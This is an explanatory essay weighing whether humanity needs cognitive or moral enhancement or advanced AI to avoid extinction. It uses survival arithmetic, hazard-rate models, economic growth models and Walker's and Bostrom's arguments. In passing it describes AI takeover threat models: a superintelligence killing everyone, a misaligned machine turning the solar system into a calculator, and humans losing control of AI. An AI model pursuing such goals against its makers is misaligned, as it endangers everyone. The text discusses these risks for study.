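# Human enhancement, advanced AI and the long-run survival of humanity

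## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some philosophers, technologists and AI researchers hold that humanity will die out unless it raises its own intelligence, improves its moral character or builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Others think these same technologies are among the most likely causes of extinction. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much more intelligent than any person would kill everyone on Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

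Both sentences could be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, limit their claim to machines built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and Bostrom reads them as wanting very advanced AI eventually, after a very long delay. Bostrom's own sentence is about never building it. By "everyone" he means the individuals now alive as well as civilisation. About 170,000 people die each day, and he hopes that very advanced AI would bring the medicine to prevent most of those deaths. Individual deaths weigh heavily on the person-affecting view taken in his 2026 paper, which judges outcomes by what they do for people who exist and not by whether further people come to exist. But every past generation has died and humanity has carried on, so ordinary mortality does not settle whether the species needs AI, and a claim about humanity's long-run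 survival has to rest on something else.

### Origins

An early, plain version of the claim comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, his 1965 paper, opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The writer James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces the opening sentence to Good's belief that only better thinking could save people from the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Good also required that the machine be docile enough to tell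 its makers how to control it, a condition that people who quote him often leave out. According to Barrat, Good's long-time assistant recalled that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) considered human enhancement alongside AI as a possible source of intelligence greater than human. He listed four ways it might arise: computers could reach it on their own; large networks could "wake up" together with their users; interfaces could become so close that users count as superhuman; or biologists could improve the brain. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely easier than AI, because a project that starts from a human being has the hardest problems already solved.

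Vinge had also hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was safer, but he could not say that it was. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and that a mind built from nothing might turn out gentler. He considered physical extinction one possible outcome. He argues in the essay that competition between companies and armies makes superhuman intelligence unavoidable if it is possible at all, and that people can at most influence how it begins, but he does not claim that humanity needs it to survive.

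Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" to the discussion in *Existential Risks*. He wrote from within transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to change human bodies and minds. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* dates transhumanism as a distinct school of thought to the 1980s. This background shows in the paper's central question of whether humanity will reach "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and he attributed most of the danger to technology. Yet he recommended promoting two of the technologies at issue here. He argued that humanity must face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that its early arrival would help against other existential risks. He made a similar case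 for raising human intelligence, though he conceded in a footnote that it would also make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions.

### Existential risk and extinction

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". For humanity, that means a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what it could become. Bostrom gives examples of both. A tyrant or terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear and then kills nearly everyone it infects, which would be extinction if nobody survived. A world government with advanced surveillance might permanently halt all further development. Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe even though people would go on living.

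The definition excludes terrible events from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's examples are a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. *Calamity Theory*, a critical study of this literature, objects in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that he sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so puts planetary-scale mass suffering in a lesser category.

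The breadth of the definition matters a good deal to the claim that humanity needs new technology. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult and humanity never gets there. It follows, as he says himself, that without technology the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe are "nil". Nobody needs evidence about asteroids or pandemics to reach that conclusion, because it comes straight out of the definition: a humanity that lived on contentedly for a million years with today's tools would count as having failed. A person who says that humanity will go *extinct* without enhancement or AI is saying something quite different, and has to show that some actual event would kill everyone. (There is a further dispute over whether posthuman descendants or machines would count as humanity surviving.)

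### Enhancement, advanced AI and alignment

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been. It can be as mundane as iodised salt, which a commenter on the forum post *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* cites as an easy way to raise children's intelligence. Many ethicists use "enhancement" more narrowly. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) reserves it for technological interventions that increase capacities that are not diseased, injured or otherwise impaired. Under that definition, giving iodine to a deficient child would probably count as therapy.

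Arguments about survival usually need gains much larger than those from iodine. Strong cognitive enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 IQ points or more. Thirty points is two standard deviations on the usual scale, enough to move an average person into about the top 2 or 3 per cent of the population. Blackford also reports the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to what is currently possible for humans, and radical enhancement, which greatly exceeds it. Writers do not use such words consistently. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a rise to one or two steps beyond Einstein as "modest", but Agar might well consider that radical or close to it.

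Moral enhancement is an intervention, usually biomedical, meant to make people more altruistic, fairer or less prone to violence. Blackford's example is a 1997 discussion by LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer of using genes to make people friendlier. They wanted to moderate violent aggression and did not expect moral perfection. A drug that reliably made its users less vengeful would also count. Raising intelligence and improving character are separate aims, and a person could gain a great deal of either without any of the other.

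It also matters whose abilities an intervention raises. Some proposals would enhance living adults, for instance by editing genes in their brain cells or linking their brains to computers. Others would enhance future children. Parents might choose among embryos based on their genomes, or doctors might make changes to an embryo's DNA that the child's descendants could inherit. Adults can consent to enhancement and use the result at once, whereas an embryo chosen in 2026 is unlikely to become a working scientist much before 2050. The commenter who mentioned iodised salt favours adult enhancement because AI may arrive before a new generation has grown up. The delay would hardly matter if the danger were building over centuries.

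Building AI is different from either. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. An AGI could do the work of an accountant, a programmer and a research chemist, and most other mental work, as well as good human professionals. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, because it does only one task. Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work; Good's ultraintelligent machine is the classic example. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is vague, and Bostrom's 2026 paper defines neither term precisely, because its argument does not depend on where the line falls.

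Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Bostrom's 2002 paper illustrates the failure with a superintelligence whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does what the request literally calls for, which requires no malice or misunderstanding of the mathematics. Its makers failed to make it also pursue the many other things they cared about.

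People disagree on whether enhanced humans would raise the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares's website describes humans as "pre-aligned" because they share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. Vinge saw this same evolved nature as a reason to worry.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that humanity needs enhancement or AI can mean that the technology is strictly necessary, that it is the best available bet, or only that it helps. Advocates switch between these meanings, and each requires a different amount of proof.

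To show that a technology helps, an advocate has to show that it removes more danger than it adds. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), makes a very short argument of this kind for human intelligence amplification (HIA). He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and he finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is exactly the best one for safety. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. Even if he is right, the argument does not show how large the reduction would be, and enhancement could still contribute little compared with, say, vaccines or arms control.

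The best-bet claim adds a comparison with every other option. The philosopher Mark Walker makes it for transhumanism. As The New Atlantis summarises his argument, more and more people are gaining the means to do enormous harm, above all through biotechnology; carrying on as usual is dangerous, and giving up the relevant knowledge would take draconian measures. He considers creating posthumans risky too, but less risky than either alternative. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, makes a more guarded best-bet claim. It presents enhancement as the path that currently looks most promising among many that could be followed once AI development has stopped, but does not suggest that humanity is lost without it.

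Good's opening sentence asserts necessity, and an argument for necessity rests on three premises:

1. The danger stays high if humanity does without the technology.
2. The technology removes more danger than it adds.
3. Nothing else does as well.

For superintelligence, the arithmetic behind the second premise is simple. Let *b* be the background risk over some period, meaning the chance of existential catastrophe from everything other than the creation of advanced AI. Let *t* be the transition risk, the one-off chance that creating superintelligence itself brings catastrophe, and let *r* be the risk that remains over the same period if the transition goes well. Building it lowers the total risk only if

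*t* + (1 − *t*) × *r* < *b*.

Suppose that *b* is 30 per cent, *t* is 10 per cent and *r* is 5 per cent. The total risk with superintelligence is then 14.5 per cent, about half the risk without it. If *t* is 30 per cent instead, the total rises to 33.5 per cent and building superintelligence increases the risk, however good the world afterwards would have been. Enhancement has no single moment of transition, but it too reduces the total risk only if enhanced people prevent more risk than they cause.

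The table below compares three imaginary cases. The percentages are invented and stand for the total chance of existential catastrophe.

| Without the technology | With the technology | With the best alternative | Strongest claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 98% | Necessary, or very nearly |
| 30% | 15% | 20% | Best bet |
| 30% | 15% | 5% | Helps |

In the middle row, the technology does better than its rival, but humanity would probably survive with the rival or with neither. The technology is therefore strictly necessary only if the alternatives fail outright, rather than doing slightly less well, which is a stronger condition than the third premise as worded. The second premise is needed for a different reason. If the danger is overwhelming and nothing else can reduce it, humanity is lost without the technology, but it may be lost with the technology as well. A person who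 believes that superintelligence would kill everyone could accept that humanity is lost without it and still have no reason to build it.

If either much more intelligent people or a safe superintelligence could reduce the danger alone, humanity also does not strictly need the other. The claim that humanity must pursue *at least one* of them is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it must pursue a particular one, but evidence for the broader claim does not show which technology to pursue.

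Finally, a claim that something is necessary for survival has to include a time period. Humanity might be fairly safe for the next century without any of these technologies and still have almost no chance of lasting a million years, because a small risk that recurs every year adds up.

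## How long humanity would last if risk stayed as it is

How quickly a small risk adds up depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability of extinction in a given period, provided humanity has survived until then. If *h*₁ is the hazard in the first century, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of lasting *n* centuries is

*S*ₙ = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

Each bracket is the chance of surviving one century, and humanity has to survive every century. If the hazard is the same each century, the formula simplifies to (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows for any *h* above zero. Humanity would last far longer on average with a hazard of one in a million per century than with one in ten, but given unlimited time extinction is certain in both cases.

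Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough for its sum over all future time to stay finite. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on AI development, uses the standard rule for a continuous hazard. If the hazard adds up to *H* over a period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 in a year, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent. The chance of survival therefore goes to zero if *H* grows without limit over time, but stays above zero if *H* levels off.

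### One in six per century

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* (2023) quotes this figure and criticizes the reasoning that often accompanies such estimates. Ord does not expect the risk to stay at that level, and his figure includes catastrophes that would leave people alive. To illustrate the formula, the table still uses one in six as the risk of extinction in the first century, and shows three paths the risk could take after that.

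| Hazard per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 6 | 16% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 12, 1 in 18, 1 in 24 and so on | 60% | 19% | 0 |
| 1 in 6, then halves every century | 70% | 70% | 70% |

At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would have a less than even chance of surviving the next four centuries. In the middle row, the hazard falls every century, but extinction is still certain eventually because the sum of the hazards grows without limit, though ever more slowly. In the bottom row, the hazards add up to only one third, and most of the danger lies in the first two or three centuries.

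A long but limited future requires a smaller reduction in risk. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting a million years if the risk stayed constant at about 0.007 per cent per century, which is still about 2,400 times lower than Ord's figure.

The Sun also limits how long humanity can last on Earth. It is slowly brightening, and in roughly a billion years it will probably make the planet too hot for complex life. Humanity would have to live somewhere else to survive beyond that, but the move isn't urgent, because a billion years is about 5,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

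### What 200,000 years of survival tell us

Before modern technology, humanity faced only natural extinction risks, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease. Nobody can estimate the total risk by counting past human extinctions, and a list of known hazards might leave some out. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided both problems by estimating the risk from how long humanity has already survived.

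Suppose the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, at a rate *μ*. The chance of surviving 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*, is then e^(−200,000*μ*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, this chance is about one in a million, so the researchers are nearly certain that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it is about one in ten, and they say with modest confidence that the true rate is below that too. If they instead start from the emergence of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

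All three numbers are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. Ord's own estimate of natural risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. If humanity faced only this risk, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting another 100,000 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting another million.

Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck, because only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can ask how long it has survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with four models of how a species comes to be capable of science. In the simplest, the ability arrives by a single chance event. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, their bounds on the extinction rate loosen by less than a factor of two, because at high extinction rates few species survive long enough to develop science late. If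 the rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, nearly all the species that reached science would have done so early, typically after about 1,000 years, and would look back on a much shorter record than humans do.

The reply fails if science cannot arrive early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species able to study its own past would have a record at least that long, however dangerous its world, so it could learn nothing about its risk from the record's length. The researchers consider this fixed timing implausible. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that the timing could have varied a good deal.

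That is a judgement about plausibility, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The objection applies less to this evidence, because the fate of other species has little to do with whether humans are here to study it. Fossil estimates for mammals go up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or roughly a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. The typical human-like species in the fossil record lasted between 600,000 and a million years. One estimate is that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the most cautious bound, but they do not necessarily threaten extinction. Communities in South Africa continued to thrive after one of the largest, 74,000 years ago.

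So humanity would probably last a very long time if natural hazards were the only threat. But the bounds only apply to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they don't cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which our ancestors never faced. Modern conditions can also make a natural danger worse. For example, air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local.

### How soft the estimates of self-made risk are

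Nothing comparable exists for the dangers people have created. Ord's total of one in six is more than 1,600 times his figure for natural risk, and he attributes only 1 in 1,000 to climate change this century. Thorstad also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the chance of civilisation collapsing by 2100 at 50 per cent. He cites a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk as well, in which participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent.

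These figures estimate different outcomes. Rees was estimating collapse, from which people might recover, while the conference participants were estimating extinction, and Ord was estimating something between the two. An estimate of collapse can't be used as an estimate of extinction, because killing everyone is difficult. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across very different environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are also likely to be more worried about it than most.

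There is also no long record to check these estimates against. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough comparison using President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were a personal impression. More recent numbers can be just as speculative. Gan's 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if it develops at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

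Another problem with using Ord's figure to test whether humanity needs advanced AI is that his one in six includes the danger from AI, which Thorstad lists with bioterrorism as a source of much of the risk that Ord and others see. A world that never builds advanced AI would avoid that part. The first premise of the necessity argument is that the danger stays high without the technology, so the relevant figure is the background risk from everything else. This must be lower than one in six if Ord is right about the total.

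Even a much lower risk would lead to the same long-run result. At a risk of 1 in 20 per century, humanity would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. At 1 in 100, the chances would be 90 per cent and 37 per cent. People who disagree about the size of the risk mostly disagree about how much time humanity has to reduce it.

### The time of perils

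Many people who think present risk is high also expect it to fall. Their view, known as the time of perils hypothesis and often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that risk will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering how to destroy themselves. Some set limits soon enough to survive, and the rest perished.

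Thorstad turns this into a simple model. Humanity faces a constant risk *r* per century for *N* centuries and a much lower risk afterwards, so its chance of reaching safety is (1 − *r*)^*N*. He takes *r* to be 20 per cent. Humanity then has a 64 per cent chance of getting through if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 11 per cent if it lasts ten, and about 1 in 70,000 if it lasts fifty. The later risk also has to be very low. Even at 1 per cent per century, humanity would be unlikely to last another 10,000 years.

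Thorstad built the model to find out whether reducing existential risk today is astronomically valuable, as many philosophers believe. He found that it is only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The same two conditions also determine whether humanity can expect a long future, and he thinks the usual reasons for believing them are weak. People consider present risk high because new technologies are so destructive. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, which by itself suggests that the risk will rise.

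Sagan hoped that wisdom would catch up with power. Ord has developed the idea by comparing humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why wisdom should increase so much or how it would cut the risk so far. On unity, he notes that at least two countries each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people. Even if a country with 5 per cent merged with all the others, its government would answer to a population only twenty times larger. He argues that its reasons to reduce existential risk would therefore become at most twenty times stronger, but the hypothesis requires a far larger change. He is also doubtful about patience, because voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

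The argument about unity seems hasty. A united humanity would have more people to protect but no rival to arm against, and much of the danger from nuclear weapons comes from rivalry. Removing the rivalry could reduce that danger by much more than a factor of twenty. Thorstad is still right that someone has to explain how such unity would come about. Advocates of enhancement believe they can answer the broader complaint about wisdom by changing people's minds or morals directly instead of waiting for them to improve.

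The astronomer Milan Ćirković also argues that settling other worlds is humanity's only viable prospect for long-term survival, and Elon Musk gives a similar reason for wanting to colonise Mars. Living on two planets would help protect humanity from asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit both in quick succession. But natural hazards make up a tiny part of the total risk on Ord's estimates, and Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth, or people determined to spread an engineered disease. Settlements light years apart might have years of warning, but humanity could not build them for many millennia. Space settlement would therefore protect humanity better against the dangers of the next million years than against those of the next few centuries.

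Thorstad concludes that these arguments are inconclusive, which is weaker than saying that the risk will stay high. He also leaves out the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He mentions this possibility in a footnote but says that the question is too large for his paper.

### Whether a richer world would be a safer one

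The most developed reason to expect the hazard to fall comes from economics. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. The idea resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) developed the idea in more detail in a revised version of the paper.

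In a model with no safety policy, the hazard depends only on the level of technology and is always above zero. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Returning to an earlier and apparently safer time would not help for long. If a disaster sent the world back to 1924, humanity would face the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong. Survival is possible only if more advanced technology eventually brings the hazard down towards zero. In that case, faster progress helps because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level.

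Nothing in this first model says that the hazard will come down. So Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for systems that detect pandemics. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, consumption is *A* × *x* and the hazard is

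*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *k*, *α* and *β* are positive constants. New technology raises the hazard if society carries on consuming all it can. Cutting *x* lowers it. The model also assumes that *β* is greater than *α*, which means that a society could reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. Without that assumption, people could avoid catastrophe only by reducing their consumption to nothing.

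While the world is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner accepts the growing danger. As the world gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives and the future they would lose in a catastrophe is worth more, so the planner starts spending on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, which would make the present a time of perils.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has some chance of avoiding self-made catastrophe for good. If it is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, as in the middle row of the table above, and catastrophe is certain in the end. If it is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is again certain. Economists' estimates are often above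 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in a simulation that begins in 1949. They set the present hazard at 0.1 per cent a year. In the simulation, it rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. They chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 per cent is an illustration, not a forecast.

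Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best for the time of perils, but he raises several objections to Aschenbrenner's original model. That model treated consumption as the source of the danger, although most people who worry about existential risk blame technology. It also assumed that more work on safety brings more safety. Thorstad's counterexample is asteroid deflection, which Ord and others advise against researching because people could use the same methods to steer an asteroid towards Earth. The 2024 model ties the hazard directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism. It does address the objection about consumption, but the asteroid example is harder to answer because the model still assumes that giving up consumption reliably reduces the hazard.

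The assumption of a sensible planner is even more doubtful. A country that pays to reduce existential risk bears the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so every country has a reason to leave the work to others. Greater wealth may not solve this problem. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society becomes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise warn that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk, and in their own calculations they let the hazard rise with consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

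Their result about stagnation also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between state hazard, which builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, and step hazard, which comes from moving to a new one. A nuclear arsenal is a state hazard, since it could be used in any year. Creating a superintelligence for the first time is largely a step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that complete stagnation would be safest if all the danger came from new steps. But the world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. In a 2025 version of the paper, they argue that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

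This supports technological progress in general, but it doesn't show that humanity needs enhancement or advanced AI. Vaccines and disease detection are also technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting them while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their model also relies on increasingly strict regulation of risky technology. A world that held back superintelligence for centuries while improving its vaccines and treaties would not be stagnating in their sense.

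The first premise is right that something must reduce the hazard if humanity is to last for a very long time, but nobody has shown that it must be enhancement or AI. An advocate of either could still argue by elimination that if wisdom will not grow by itself, richer countries will not cooperate and space settlement will come too late, then perhaps only a more capable mind can bring the hazard down. This argument requires the alternatives to fail, and Thorstad shows only that nobody has yet made a convincing case that they will succeed. Whether enhancement or AI is needed depends on how far institutions, defences and restraint could lower the risk without them.

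## Whether institutions, defences and restraint could be enough

Mark Walker's 2009 essay "Ship of Fools" gives the plainest argument that ordinary safeguards will fail. Its best-bet case for transhumanism starts from the fear that biotechnology will let many people cause mass destruction. Humanity could give up the dangerous technologies, carry on as it does now, or create posthumans who are cleverer and more virtuous than we are. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, Walker accepts that creating them "may be a very dangerous social experiment", but argues that a future with only humans will probably end in extinction.

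### Walker's three options

Walker thinks that giving up a technology, which he calls "relinquishment", is close to impossible. Verdoux (2009) quotes his reasons in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*. To be safe from the misuse of genetic engineering, people would have to destroy all existing tools and knowledge as well as stop new research. Walker compares this with Prohibition in the United States, which failed partly because the knowledge and equipment for brewing were everywhere. The ban would also have to be worldwide, and no country with advanced genetics would give up the technology without good assurance that others were doing the same. Verdoux adds that a ban would drive the work underground, where amateurs would take less care than professionals in a laboratory.

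These are good reasons to doubt a total ban, but weaker reasons to doubt a partial one. Governments can hold back a technology without erasing the knowledge of it if they can control a scarce ingredient. Anyone can brew beer from sugar and yeast, but an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to make that only nine states have the bomb, although the basic physics has been public for decades. Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known enthusiast for radical technology, favours what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment, as Verdoux mentions in a footnote.

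Carrying on as now, or "steady as she goes", means using new technology to change the world but not people. Walker complains that the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who defends this limit, has no plan for technologies that can serve both peaceful and destructive ends. That may be fair, but others might have a plan. A reader who commented on the reply to Walker in The New Atlantis agrees that new technologies will be needed against the dangers created by existing ones, but calls this "completely orthogonal" to whether to re-engineer human beings. A faster vaccine, for instance, protects people without making them cleverer or kinder.

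Walker (2012) later explored such a remedy himself in *Human Extinction and Farsighted Universal Surveillance*. He suggests that microscopic sensors placed everywhere could reduce some of the threat from genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Software would mask details of people's private lives that are irrelevant to security. He thinks the masking might even improve security, because it would make the public more willing to accept the sensors.

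Walker's case for his third option rests on comparing posthumans with the people who would otherwise hold the same weapons. Posthumans, he writes, "probably won't have much more capacity for evil than we have", or than we will have shortly. He reasons that if a lone biologist can already end civilisation, a more capable being can't do much worse and might do far more good. The New Atlantis replies that Walker lacks imagination, since neuroscience could open up new forms of pain and degradation. His premise is also flawed because extinction limits how much harm an attacker can do to humanity, but not how likely the attack is to succeed. Suppose a human attacker had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and a posthuman attacker had a one in ten chance. The worst outcome would be the same, but the posthuman would be a hundred times more likely to cause it.

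Walker could answer that his posthumans wouldn't attack anyone, because he wants them to be more virtuous as well as more intelligent. The writer in The New Atlantis finds this close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that if the project to make better beings works, they will behave better. The writer also doubts that people would recognise posthuman virtue, just as a cat doesn't understand that being fed less than it wants is good for it. Finally, the writer asks why the wisest and best people don't run the world today, and why they would be more likely to if technology had produced them.

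That last question raises a difficulty for Walker's argument, because creating virtuous posthumans would not take the virus-making equipment away from anybody else. The posthumans would still have to govern everyone who remained dangerous, and they would need police, inspectors and international agreements to do it, just as ordinary leaders do. Better leaders alone seem unlikely to save us if those institutions can't work, and if they can, ordinary leaders might be able to run them well enough.

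Verdoux reaches Walker's conclusion from a gloomier premise, that technology created most of the danger. Bostrom's 2002 list has 23 categories of existential risk, compared with one or two before 1945. The count is a poor measure of danger, since four of the categories are catch-alls for the unforeseen and any of the others might be very improbable. Verdoux makes a better argument from history, that much of what people call progress consists of solving problems that earlier inventions caused. If engineers one day build tiny robots to stop other tiny robots from consuming the living world, they will only have restored the safety people had before either kind existed.

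Verdoux nevertheless supports creating posthumans, accepting that this would make self-destruction more likely but arguing that the alternatives would increase the danger even more. Those alternatives are banning whole fields of research, leaving human biology alone, and returning to hunting and gathering, which could not feed anything like the present population. Verdoux does not consider stronger institutions as an alternative. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, a shorter statement of the argument under the author's other name, concedes in a note that defensive technologies might grow as fast as the risks. Because the argument depends on ruling out the alternatives, it is weakened by omitting the most promising ones.

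### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines those alternatives much more closely. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known that a bomb would need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb could have been made with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery.

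Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Most people pursue money, comfort or status, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

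Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Today, the death of 15 per cent would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, far more than the two world wars and the 1918 influenza caused together, but nearly seven billion people would survive. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology threatened the species. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warns against relying too much on governance.

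The remedy depends on who could do the damage and why.

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's illustration | What could prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| Powerful states gain from attacking first | A nuclear first strike leaves the attacker almost unharmed | A global authority that can restrain states |
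| Millions of people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | A global authority that makes every state regulate |
| A new technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution before anyone uses it |

The danger in the bottom row is the hardest to govern because nobody intends any harm. During the Second World War, American scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, their successors expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in the later calculation. Surveillance would not have revealed that error, though a world without military rivals would have had more time to check such calculations.

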